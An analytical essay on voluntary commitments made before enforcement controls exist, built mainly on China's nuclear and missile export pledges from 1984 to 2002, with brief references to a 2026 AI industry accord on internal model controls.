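# Whether voluntary commitments are kept when the controls needed to carry them out do not yet exist

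## What it means to promise before the controls exist

Governments and companies sometimes promise restraint before they have the laws, staff or monitoring they would need to deliver it. In November 2000 China's Foreign Ministry promised not to help other countries build ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, and to publish "at an early date" a list of missile-related goods needing an export licence (full text in *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000). *China Issues Missile Export Controls* (Gordon, 2002) reports that Beijing released the list 21 months later, in August 2002. In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord promising "robust internal controls" over their most capable AI models (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The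 Western Journal, 2026). The companies agreed dates for some of those controls only on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported.

In both cases, the promise was public for a time while the means of keeping it were missing or incomplete. During that time, other governments, customers and rivals had to decide how far to rely on the promise.

### Commitments, controls and regimes

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce at the time it is made. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2009) defines a treaty, by contrast, as "a formal agreement between sovereign states". A pledge can still have consequences. The United States waived sanctions on Chinese firms in return for China's 2000 pledge, but the waiver did not cover future transfers, so China still had something to lose. A pledge can also become law later, as China's did in 2002, and the signatories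 of the 2026 accord acknowledge that theirs might.

Internal controls are the means by which a promiser governs its own people and agents. For a state, they are a law, a control list (the official list of goods and technologies that need an export licence), an office that grants or refuses licences, customs checks and penalties. For a firm, they are written rules, a team responsible for them, monitoring, audit and board oversight. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes a narrower usage in the 2026 accord, where "internal controls" means only the monitoring of models, and the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee are three further layers. All four layers are internal controls in the wider sense.

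States can use the threat of fines to govern exporters. Firms have to govern AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computer systems by themselves and cannot fear a fine in any obvious sense. A firm therefore probably has to rely more than a state does on monitoring and on limiting what the agent can access.

Four international arrangements recur in the export cases:

- The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is a binding treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 1970 and 191 states have joined, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office.
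- IAEA safeguards are the technical measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, or MTCR, describes itself as "an informal political understanding among states". Its 35 members, China not among them, apply common limits to missile exports, above all to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.
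- The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a voluntary association of 48 governments, China among them since 2004, that apply shared guidelines to exports of nuclear and nuclear-related goods.

Unlike the NPT, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are not legally binding and have no inspectors. The MTCR says it has "no regime-wide compliance or verification provisions", and the Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves every decision on an export application to national authorities. A government that promises to follow either set of guidelines is therefore promising, in practice, to run a national licensing system.

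### One licence application, four stages

People who say a control exists can mean four things. A declared control is one that somebody has announced. An enacted control is part of written rules. An operating control has staff who use it. An effective control is backed by evidence of changed conduct.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell gyroscopes to a buyer in Iran. Gyroscopes are dual-use goods because they can help steer a survey ship or a missile.

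In the spring of 2001 the control is declared. The company's manager may have read that a licence will be necessary, but there is no published list in which to look up gyroscopes. The government does have some means of acting. According to Liu (2002), the Chinese official who explained the new rules to reporters in *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles*, China had carried out its missile policy by "administrative means" since 1992. An official can presumably telephone the company and stop the sale, but only if he hears of it.

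The premier signed the regulation on 22 August 2002, enacting the control. As Liu described the process, a company that wants to sell the gyroscopes for civilian use registers with the foreign trade ministry and submits certificates naming the end user and the end use. The buyer guarantees that it will not put the gyroscopes to any other use, or pass them on without Beijing's consent. The ministry decides jointly with the Foreign Ministry and other departments, and cases that bear on state security go to the State Council and the Central Military Commission. If this type of gyroscope is not on the control list, a catch-all control still requires the company to apply for a licence when it knows or should know that the goods will go directly into a programme for missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine, the loss of its trading licence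 or prosecution.

So far the control exists only on paper. It operates once somebody reads the application, asks an engineer what the gyroscopes can do, and checks the crate at the port. Eight days after the signing, a reporter asked Liu how the rules would affect Chinese exports, and he answered that they "are just being applied" and that he could say more in a few months. A control can also operate in one place and not in another. In late 2005, the export control specialist Anupam Srivastava, writing in the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*, put the customs administration's staff at 46,000. Many customhouses had large X-ray machines, but Dandong, on the border with North Korea, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.

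Even in a well-staffed office, an official can follow every step of the procedure and still approve gyroscopes meant for a missile programme, having concluded that they are for a survey ship. Srivastava found China's missile control list virtually identical to the MTCR's. He thought the main weakness was that officials read the military uses of dual-use goods too narrowly when they judged applications, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran. The control is effective only if it stops sales that would have fed a missile programme. Richard Boucher, the US State Department's spokesman, applied that standard when the rules came out. Gordon reported that he wanted "a real reduction in problematic exports by Chinese entities".

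Scholars of organisations call a lasting gap of this kind decoupling. It can occur between policy and practice, when an organisation adopts a rule but never carries it out, or between practice and purpose, when the organisation carries out the rule but this has no effect on what the rule was meant to change.

The stages need not come in order. Officials can run an informal check for years before anyone writes it down, as China claimed to have done since 1992, and a written rule can remain on the books after the staff who applied it have left. Dates also need careful reading. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the AI companies' deadline of 31 December 2026 is for a roadmap and timetable for their technical controls, so a company could meet it while those controls are still only declared.

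### Three kinds of pledge

Some promises hardly need controls. If a government promises not to sell a finished missile that its own arsenal builds, or a chief executive promises to hold back a model until the spring, the leaders can keep the promise themselves by declining to sign the contract or approve the release.

A control-dependent pledge is one that the promiser can keep only by governing many other actors. One example is a promise that no company or individual in China will ship parts to a foreign missile programme. Another is the AI companies' promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Lastly, a pledge to build controls is a promise to create the rules or bodies themselves, such as a control list, an internal team or an auditor, often by a set date.

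A single document usually mixes these kinds of promise, and its wording can hide the mixture. In 2000, China's Foreign Ministry declared that "China has no intention to assist" other countries' missile programmes. Read narrowly, that concerns only the government's own intentions, which the leadership can control by itself. US officials read it as a commitment about Chinese exporters too, and the rest of the statement supports their reading because it promised licensing for "all Chinese entities and individuals". The distinction is also less clear when the state owns the exporter. According to the transcript in Disarmament Diplomacy, when a reporter asked whether the Chinese government had known of earlier missile sales, Boucher called it a hard question because some Chinese entities had close government connections or were parts of ministries.

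Control-dependent pledges should suffer most when controls are missing. Even a sincere leader needs timely notice of a shipment, a rule that forbids it, a port officer who can hold it, and a penalty that deters other exporters. If any of these is missing, shipments can go out against the leader's wishes, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the leader was unable or unwilling to stop them.

When the leadership can keep a promise by its own decision, it has much less room for that excuse, and a breach is strong evidence that it chose to break the promise. A pledge to build controls starts from their absence, and the obstacles are a lack of time, expertise or will. Liu explained the long wait for China's list by its technical detail and the number of fields whose experts had to contribute. That may well be true, but it is difficult to check from outside, and it would have been easier to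 judge if the pledge had set a deadline instead of saying "an early date".

This reasoning can be tested. If promises break because controls are missing, pledges that depend on those controls should fail often while they are missing and less often once they operate. Promises that the leadership can keep by its own decision should hold up about equally well in both periods. If those promises break too, the problem is the leadership's unwillingness, and new licensing offices or audit teams will not fix it. A promiser who could have built the controls but put it off falls in between, having in a sense chosen to be unable to keep the promise.

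Testing the prediction means asking the same four questions of every case:

1. What did the promiser promise? The exact words decide which kind of pledge it was, and what would count as a breach.
2. What controls existed that day? Promisers often point to measures already in place, as China did in 2000, and outsiders may have no way to inspect them.
3. When did the controls begin to operate? The date of a law is easy to find. The date on which trained staff began to refuse applications is much harder to find, and it is the one that matters here.
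4. What conduct followed? Kept promises count as much as broken ones, though they make less news.

### Why compliance is hard to measure

Compliance means conduct that matches the pledge, whatever the reason. Outsiders seldom see the conduct itself, only the breaches that someone caught, and the number caught depends partly on how hard people looked.

In a hypothetical country without export controls, companies make 20 forbidden shipments a year, and outsiders detect 10% of them. After controls begin to operate, forbidden shipments fall to 10 a year, and the share detected rises to 40% because there are now licence files, customs records and inspectors.

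| Invented example | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shipments | 20 | 10 |
| Share detected | 10% | 40% |
| Known breaches | 2 | 4 |

Known breaches have doubled even though the actual number has halved. Anyone who counts press reports would conclude that the promise had failed. A neighbouring country that made the same promise but built no controls would still have 2 known breaches and would look more honest.

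The number of known breaches equals the number of real breaches multiplied by the share detected, so it rises whenever detection improves by a larger factor than conduct does. In the example, detection improved fourfold while real breaches only halved. The number of known breaches can also fall when conduct has not improved. If exporters learn to hide and detection drops from 10% to 5%, the same 20 shipments produce 1 known breach instead of 2, and the country seems to have reformed. Calculating the real number of breaches requires the detection rate, but that rate is a share of the real number, which nobody has counted.

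China's record is especially hard to assess. In 2005, according to Srivastava's article for the Arms Control Association, China published no figures for licence applications, approvals, refusals or prosecutions, and it relied mainly on foreign intelligence to uncover illicit deals. A count of known Chinese breaches therefore largely reflects what foreign agencies noticed and chose to make public. Boucher said that the high standard of evidence behind US sanctions was one reason they took so long to decide, so a sanction announced after a new control begins may punish a shipment made before it. The accused may also dispute the facts. Liu called the US sanctions imposed since November 2000 unwarranted and said Washington had given China no detailed account of the alleged transfers.

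AI companies should expect the same effect. A firm that starts to monitor its agents will probably find more incidents in the first months than in the whole unmonitored year before. The best evidence comes from places that inspect a known and reasonably random share of the traffic, because breaches per hundred inspections, unlike a raw count, can be compared over time.

Even a complete count of shipments would not show what the promiser would have done without promising. Scholars of treaties have argued about this baseline problem for decades. In *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, Lupu asks whether countries follow international law because it changes their behaviour or would have met its requirements anyway. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) says that a treaty constrains if signing alters what a state does, and screens if the states that sign are mostly those already inclined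 to behave that way. Compliance would be high in either case. To isolate the effect of the commitment, von Stein argued, a researcher has to control for everything that led states to sign.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins accepted that the selection problem is real but disputed von Stein's theory and statistics. They replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not rule out a constraining effect. That seems right, and it applies to pledges too. In the invented example, suppose shipments would have fallen from 20 to 13 anyway, because the main foreign buyer had learned to make the parts at home. The promise and its controls then account for a drop of 3, and the buyer for a drop of 7.

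Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high because states write treaties that ask for little beyond what they would have done anyway. This problem may well be worse for voluntary pledges, since a government or company that drafts its own pledge has even more freedom to ask little of itself. But pledges are also easy to make, so they attract promisers who never intend to keep them, which lowers compliance.

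Rewards also complicate the baseline. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reported that less than an hour after China's announcement in November 2000, Washington waived the sanctions and said it would again process licences for launching US satellites on Chinese rockets. Any later fall in Chinese missile exports could have come from the promise, the new controls, or a wish to keep the launch business.

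## China's nuclear export pledges, 1984 to 1998

China first promised restraint in nuclear exports in 1984, thirteen years before it published rules for licensing nuclear equipment exports. It joined the IAEA that year, and the head of its delegation told the agency's general conference that China would ask buyers of its nuclear materials and equipment to accept IAEA safeguards. The speech appears in *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Congressional Research Service background paper from September 1996. Officials later stated the policy as three principles: nuclear exports must serve peaceful purposes, the recipient must accept IAEA safeguards, and nobody may transfer the goods to a third country without China's consent.

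The delegate was also China's minister of nuclear industry, and in the 1980s his ministry decided for itself what its trading firms could sell abroad. Medeiros (2005), in *Chasing the Dragon*, a RAND Corporation study that draws on interviews with Chinese and Western officials, found that other ministries had little or no say. The government had also told the nuclear industry to earn much of its own funding, so the officials who could refuse an export needed the money it would bring in.

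At least one Chinese sale had already helped China's main regional rival, India. In 1982 an international broker supplied India's nuclear weapons programme with Chinese heavy water, which some reactors use as a coolant. Medeiros treats China as an unwitting supplier in that case, but not in Pakistan's. In the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a nuclear weapon design along with materials and technology, and he presumes that China's most senior leaders made that decision. Both cases are relevant to judging any later Chinese claim of ignorance.

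By Medeiros's account, the 1984 promise ended China's worst exports of unsafeguarded nuclear material, to South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and India, but nuclear exports to Iran, Pakistan and Algeria continued. A 1987 regulation, at first an internal document, controlled materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium, but not equipment or technology.

China joined the NPT on 9 March 1992, which turned much of the pledge into a treaty obligation. Article I forbids China to help any state without nuclear weapons to make them. Under Article III, it may not supply such a state with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce fissile material unless IAEA safeguards apply to that material. But the treaty does not specify what export control laws its members need, and China issued none for nuclear equipment until 1997. The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) took over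 from the ministry in 1993. It approved exports with a "ratification document" instead of a licence, according to *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998* (Cupitt and Murayama 1999), which drew on interviews with officials in Beijing and Shanghai. CNNC sometimes consulted other bodies first. When US diplomats asked in the mid-1990s to see China's internal control lists, Chinese officials assured them that the lists existed but refused to show them.

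China handled chemical exports differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention does specify export control duties, and China issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, sixteen months before it ratified the convention. The government could evidently write export rules when a treaty required them, so the lack of nuclear rules probably reflected priorities as much as capacity.

In November 1995 the Chinese government declared in a white paper that only designated companies could export nuclear goods, that they had to apply for approval for each export, and that IAEA safeguards would cover all exports of nuclear materials and equipment. By then a state company had delivered magnets to Pakistan.

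### The ring magnets

Between December 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese company reportedly delivered 5,000 ring magnets in three shipments to the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, where Pakistan had a uranium enrichment plant that was not under IAEA safeguards. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in a cylinder, and ring magnets can form part of the bearing that holds the top of the cylinder in place. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on press reports of US intelligence, put the price at about $70,000.

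The seller was China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of CNNC, according to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*. Iran Watch's company profile, *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)*, describes it as CNNC's import and export arm, founded in 1980. CNNC answered directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, under Premier Li Peng.

The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, discovered the sale through an intercept about a year after the deal was struck, according to an account that the reporter who broke the story wrote for the Hoover Institution. His article ran on the front page of the Washington Times on 5 February 1996. In January 1997 the State Department confirmed in a report that a Chinese entity had transferred "a large number of ring magnets" for Pakistan's enrichment programme.

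Beijing's account of the sale changed. In February 1996 Vice Foreign Minister Li Zhaoxing did not deny the sale and defended it as "peaceful nuclear cooperation". In the four months of talks that followed, Chinese negotiators refused to confirm or deny it, but said any such deal would have been a routine commercial transaction, unlikely to interest top officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* reported this position when the talks ended. On 10 May, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), the Chinese were about to affirm publicly that they had been unaware of the transfer. Cupitt and Murayama give the most careful version of the claim: that Beijing had neither ordered nor approved the transfer "as a matter of policy".

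Chinese negotiators also argued that the magnets were not a controlled item. Suppliers of nuclear goods keep a "trigger list" of items that they may export only under IAEA safeguards, and ring magnets did not appear on it by name. The Los Angeles Times reported that US officials conceded this but replied that the spirit of the NPT ruled out anything that would help a state without nuclear weapons to build them. But Pressler (1996), in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, a speech to the Senate two days after the story broke, said that an agreement with the IAEA strictly controlled such magnets. A witness from the Wisconsin Project, a research group, argued in its *Testimony* that the sale broke both Article I and Article III of the NPT.

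Similar magnets go into stereo equipment and windscreen wipers, so a control list that covered all of them would be absurd. But the manufacturer had made these to fit Pakistan's centrifuge, which brings them close to the treaty's words "especially designed or prepared". The Chinese argument is therefore a better defence of a customs officer who let the crates through than of the company that filled the order.

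US law required sanctions if Secretary of State Warren Christopher found that China had "willfully" exported sensitive nuclear weapons technology, so the decision depended on what the Chinese government had known about the sale. At the end of February he asked the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, to suspend new financing for deals in China while he sought more information. Boeing, which sold aircraft there, and Westinghouse, which had deals pending with CNNC itself, told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business. By mid-April the bank had approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft to China. On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions because it had no evidence that the Chinese government had "willfully aided or abetted" Pakistan's weapons programme through the sale.

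### Did Beijing know?

The low price of the magnets is the best evidence for the claim of ignorance. Three years earlier, China had signed a $500 million contract to build a power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and Li Peng attended the ceremony. The magnet order was worth only about $70,000, and a sales manager could easily have handled it without telling senior officials. The magnets were simple goods, no published list named them, and no outside ministry had to approve the sale. Medeiros's later interviews also lend the claim some support. Chinese officials told him that the affair had shown them how inadequate their internal controls were. They would be less likely to draw that lesson from a sale they had ordered, though officials who had ordered it and been caught might have found it a convenient thing to say.

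However, China reportedly had earlier ties to the buyer. Chinese scientists were said to have worked at Kahuta, and the Reagan administration reportedly had convincing evidence in the 1980s that China was helping Pakistan run the enrichment plant there. If the 1995 white paper described the system accurately, someone in government approved the export. CIA director John Deutch reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials at some level had probably done so, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the US Trade Representative's office objected that there was no solid proof. A speaker at a House International Relations Committee hearing later claimed there was evidence that Chinese officials "knew about and orchestrated" the transfer.

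Washington's acceptance of the claim proves little, because Washington had reasons to want it to be true. Exporters were applying pressure, China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in March 1996, the United States had sent two aircraft carriers, and Christopher wanted Chinese support for peace talks on Korea. The finding also rested partly on China's own word. When the US official Lynn Davis was asked to defend the finding in Beijing that November, she said Washington had "worked with the Chinese to come to an understanding" of what had happened, according to the *Transcript* of her press conference.

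Christopher found no proof that senior officials knew about the sale, but this does not establish that they were unaware of it, or that nobody in the Chinese state knew. CNNC approved nuclear exports, and its own subsidiary made the sale. Li Peng could therefore have "neither ordered nor approved" the sale even if CNNC, the only export control office China had, did. Somebody in the nuclear industry probably knew exactly where the magnets were going. It remains unproven whether anyone told the leaders, who had built a system in which nobody was obliged to tell them.

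Cupitt and Murayama report that US officials responded to this excuse by arguing that if China's leaders had not known about the exports, China needed controls that would let them know.

### The pledge of 11 May 1996

The day after the sanctions decision, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities".

The sentence does not make clear whether "China" means the government alone or every company in the country. That was the obvious point to clarify, because the government had earlier disowned a state company's sale. "Will not" refers only to the future, so the sentence contains no admission about the past.

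The broadest words in the pledge were "provide assistance". The 1984 promise covered nuclear materials and equipment, and a company could argue that a magnet was neither, but supplying a magnet for a centrifuge bearing is plainly assistance. Cupitt and Murayama read the pledge as also banning exchanges of staff and technology with the facilities it covered. The pledge did not mention ring magnets, but John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that China later confirmed it covered magnets of the kind sold to Pakistan (*Transcript* of his Beijing press conference).

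Because the pledge referred to "unsafeguarded" "facilities", it depended on whether the plant receiving help was under safeguards, not on whether the whole country was. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China had not yet joined, require "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all the buyer's declared nuclear sites. China's wording allowed it to keep building the Chashma reactor, which was to have IAEA safeguards, while Kahuta remained closed to inspectors. China could also keep working with Iran, an NPT member whose declared sites were open to inspection but which the United States suspected of running a secret weapons programme.

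The Los Angeles Times reported that the deal also required China to agree specifically not to sell ring magnets to states without nuclear weapons, and not to cooperate with nuclear programmes in states outside the NPT. The second condition, taken literally, would have ended work at Chashma. Neither condition appeared in the spokesman's statement, and the Congressional Research Service cites officials as saying that China had rejected repeated US requests to make the broader pledges publicly. China did agree to consult Washington on export controls, but the published sentence provides for no list, deadline, licensing office or means of enforcement.

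The novelty of the promise is also debatable. A US summary of arms control achievements, reproduced by Iran Watch, called it "a significant new commitment". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that China had claimed since 1984 to require IAEA safeguards and had been bound by the NPT since 1992. I think each view is only partly right. The word "assistance" closed a real gap, but the promise gave companies willing to ignore the earlier one no additional reason to comply.

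Soon after the pledge, on 30 August 1996, the State Department protested to Beijing over the alleged delivery of a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment for Pakistan's nuclear facilities, according to WISE International, citing a Washington Times report on a CIA memorandum. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Chinese Proliferation Cases* (1997) lists the same case under October 1996. Neither is the date of the shipment, which may have left China before the pledge.

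Later US assessments, collected in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), grew milder but never cleared China. For the second half of 1996, just after the pledge, the CIA director named China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. For 1998, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reported "some contacts" between Chinese entities and that programme. For early 2003, the CIA director said only that he could not rule out such contacts. This looks like improvement, though Pakistan may have needed less help by then, or the suppliers may have become better at hiding their dealings.

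### The controls of 1997 and 1998

China put its first legal controls on nuclear equipment in place a year after the pledge, and the rest followed quickly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | State Council circular on nuclear exports, with a preliminary control list |
| 10 September 1997 | Public regulations on nuclear exports, with a full control list |
| 16 October 1997 | China joins the Zangger Committee, the group of exporters that keeps the trigger list |
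| June 1998 | Regulations on dual-use nuclear goods |

Cupitt and Murayama date the last step to 10 June, and Kan dates it to 17 June. On either date, China kept its promise to issue those rules by the middle of 1998. This is a clear case of a government keeping a pledge to build controls, and unlike the later promise of a missile list, the pledge had a deadline.

China's regulations of September 1997 allowed only companies designated by the State Council to export nuclear goods. A company applied first to the China Atomic Energy Agency, which had 15 days to review the application. Applications for nuclear material then went to the Commission on Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, and those for equipment generally went to the foreign trade ministry. These bodies had another 15 days, which they could extend once. Cases involving national security or diplomacy went to the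 Foreign Ministry and the State Council, with no time limit. The foreign trade ministry issued the permit, and customs checked it at the port. The buyer's government had to promise to use the goods peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards on them and not resell them without China's consent.

These rules would have made the magnet sale much harder to excuse. From May 1997, Chinese law barred transfers to unsafeguarded facilities, so a company could no longer justify sending goods to Kahuta by arguing that the control list did not name them. Whether the list covered ring magnets could still have been disputed, because it matched the trigger list that had caused the earlier disagreement. The 1998 rules also allowed the foreign trade ministry to control dual-use goods not on its list.

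The nuclear industry kept a role in the first stage of export review, however. Cupitt and Murayama describe the China Atomic Energy Agency and CNNC almost as one body, and they heard that the two had drawn up the lists and regulations without much input from the rest of the industry. At the foreign trade ministry, a division of about ten people reviewed exports related to weapons of mass destruction and could consult more than 200 outside experts. The division had barely begun this work when a government reorganisation in 1998 cut the department it belonged to, which had about 40 people, by some 30%. The Foreign Ministry's new arms control department had 30 staff.

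By mid-1998, Chinese officials said they had processed two licences for nuclear materials, one for heavy water to Japan and one for uranium concentrate, and a few other nuclear licences. They reported no violations. These cases show that the system was operating, but they are too few to show much about whether it was effective. Chinese officials did not directly check what foreign buyers did with the goods, and one told Cupitt and Murayama that China relied on "trust" more than on verification. As late as 2005, Pinkston told a US commission that Chinese customs officials were only beginning to focus on export controls and had limited means of investigating illegal transfers (*Testimony of Daniel A. Pinkston*, 2005).

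### The assurance on Iran

In October 1997 China promised the United States that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001) describes this as a secret agreement. According to Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official whom Cupitt and Murayama quote, China would still complete a few existing projects, which Washington did not consider dangerous. It had already suspended the sale of two power reactors, cancelled a plant for converting uranium, and turned down Iranian requests for other sensitive equipment and technology.

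The conversion plant mattered most. It would have turned uranium ore into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The prospective seller was the China National Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, apparently the same trading company that had sold the ring magnets. China's leaders claimed not to have heard of the $70,000 magnet sale. They could not have claimed ignorance of the plant, because US officials had raised it with them and Chinese experts were travelling to Iran to build it near Esfahan. To keep the promise, they needed only to tell a state company to stop, without relying on customs officers to identify nuclear equipment.

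China had less to lose by giving up the reactor sale. It had agreed the sale with Iran in 1992, and in April 1995 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen publicly defended it, saying that no international law forbade it. In September he told US Secretary of State Warren Christopher that the sale would not go ahead, but shortly afterwards he said that China had only suspended it. China and Iran had been quarrelling over designs, money and sites, and some US officials suspected that Iran could not pay. The sale might well have collapsed without any promise, so its suspension is weak evidence of China's restraint.

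By Einhorn's account, China then kept its promises. Kan's overview of later US intelligence reports also suggests this, since it lists nuclear and missile technology among Chinese supplies to Pakistan, but only missile technology among those to Iran. Statements by two US officials are some evidence against it. In 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that Chinese entities "remain involved with nuclear and missile programs in Pakistan and Iran", in some cases without their government's knowledge, though he did not distinguish between the two countries or between the two kinds of programme. In 2014 a State Department official called China's economy the primary source of high technology and materials for the programmes of Iran and North Korea. Both complaints are about companies and goods, which Beijing needed the licensing system to control.

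### What the United States certified

China wanted access to American nuclear technology, which it would gain under a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement signed with the United States in 1985. Congress attached conditions, and the agreement was not implemented for more than twelve years because no president would certify that China had met them. According to Cupitt and Murayama, certifying meant assuring Congress that China was a "reliable and responsible member" of the international effort against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration told Beijing that it would not certify China without a better system of nuclear export controls. China gave the Iran assurance at the October 1997 summit, where the two presidents announced that certification would go ahead, and Clinton signed the certification on 12 January 1998.

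Clinton signed four months after China's nuclear export regulations appeared and five months before its dual-use rules did. The administration could cite written rules, China's place on the Zangger Committee and a further promise, but almost no record of licensing decisions. The incentive had therefore worked well for getting controls enacted. Once Clinton had signed, however, Washington had less to offer in return for the slower work of staffing and enforcing them. In 2005 Medeiros still considered enforcement by far the weakest part of China's system.

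The magnet sale and the Iranian projects fit the expectation that missing controls do the most harm to promises about other people's conduct. The promise on exports to Pakistan failed while the nuclear industry was approving its own sales, and complaints became milder after other ministries gained a say in them. The large projects in Iran stopped when China's leaders decided to stop them. They halted the reactor projects in 1995, before any of the new controls existed, and the conversion plant by 1997.

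But the two cases differ in more than the need for controls. The United States was watching Esfahan closely but learned of the magnets from an intercept, so China was more likely to be caught if it broke its word on Iran. Pakistan was also a much closer partner. Cupitt and Murayama thought that demanding full-scope safeguards would clearly strain China's relations with Pakistan, and China declined to demand them. China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma on 5 May 2004, shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because the contract predated its membership, the group's rule on full-scope safeguards did not apply. The leadership was free to refuse that sale, so a gap in export controls does not explain it.

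## China's missile export pledges, 1992 to 2026

China told the United States in November 1991 and February 1992 that it would follow the MTCR's guidelines, but it published no rules on missile exports until August 2002. In between, it made two more missile promises, and each of the three brought relief from American sanctions. The table draws mainly on Kan's chronology for the US Congress.

| Pledge | China's promise | Washington's side | Later allegations |
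|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 and February 1992 | To abide by the MTCR guidelines | Waiver in March 1992 of sanctions from June 1991 | 34 M-11 missiles delivered to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| October 1994 | Not to export missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | Waiver in November 1994 of sanctions from August 1993 | Missile parts and technology for Pakistan and Iran |
| November 2000 | Not to help other countries build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish a control list | Waiver of sanctions over past transfers, and a fresh start on satellite licences | 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan in early 2001 |

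China's pledges covered two kinds of exports. Its leaders can decide on their own to withhold complete missiles above the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which fall under the regime's Category I. Category II consists largely of parts, materials and technology, so keeping a promise about it depends on export controls.

### The promises of 1992 and 1994

China had good reasons to keep selling missiles. According to Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, Chinese sales of conventional arms fell steeply from the early 1990s, and missiles became a niche product because MTCR members had restricted their own exports. Missile sales also brought influence. Saudi Arabia gave Beijing diplomatic recognition after buying Chinese intermediate-range missiles. A sincere promise to follow the MTCR would therefore have meant giving up sales and influence, unlike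 the undemanding commitments that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about.

In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese state companies for sending missile technology to Pakistan. One was China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which also launched satellites, and the other was China Precision Machinery Import/Export Corporation (CPMIEC). That November, according to Medeiros, China said it "intends to abide by the guidelines and parameters of the MTCR", and it confirmed this in a letter to President George H. W. Bush the following spring. The United States waived the sanctions on 23 March 1992.

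Eight months later, Kan reports, China delivered 34 M-11 short-range ballistic missiles to Pakistan. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September, rather than in retaliation for it. Whatever the motive, senior officials very likely approved the delivery, so a licensing office would have made no difference. If the report is correct, China's leaders either chose to break the promise or believed that the guidelines allowed the sale.

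The guidelines left room for argument about range. If a manufacturer said its missile carried 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, the missile would fall short of the 300-kilometre limit on those figures. With a 500-kilogram warhead, however, it would fly further, probably past 300 kilometres. In the joint statement of 4 October 1994, China accepted that a missile's "inherent capability" counts, so a seller can no longer escape the limit by quoting the range for a heavy load.

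The sanctions that preceded this joint statement, imposed in August 1993, covered China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry and several related state bodies, but the official charge concerned only Category II technology. American officials did not formally conclude that China had transferred complete M-11s until 2000, eight years after the reported delivery. So when Washington waived the sanctions four weeks after the joint statement, it had not settled whether China had committed the most serious breach of its first promise by transferring complete missiles.

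The two governments also left it unclear what China had promised about parts. The MTCR has guidelines, which set out the policy, and an annex, which lists the controlled goods. In 1996 a State Department fact sheet described China as committed to both. In 2000 a Senate committee reported that the State Department had argued to Congress that China had accepted the guidelines but not the annex. Without the annex, a promise to follow the guidelines leaves it largely unclear which gyroscopes or grades of steel a company may sell. China may also have accepted only the original 1987 guidelines. Under the 1993 revision, suppliers should presume against exporting missiles intended for any weapon of mass destruction, and Kan found it unclear whether China followed that.

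By Yuan's account, Chinese sales shifted during the 1990s from complete missile systems to dual-use parts and technology, and the number of buyers shrank to a few, including Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. The shift may have occurred because China's leaders stopped only the sales they controlled directly, or because Pakistan, having acquired M-11s, now wanted to build its own missiles. Both explanations are probably partly true.

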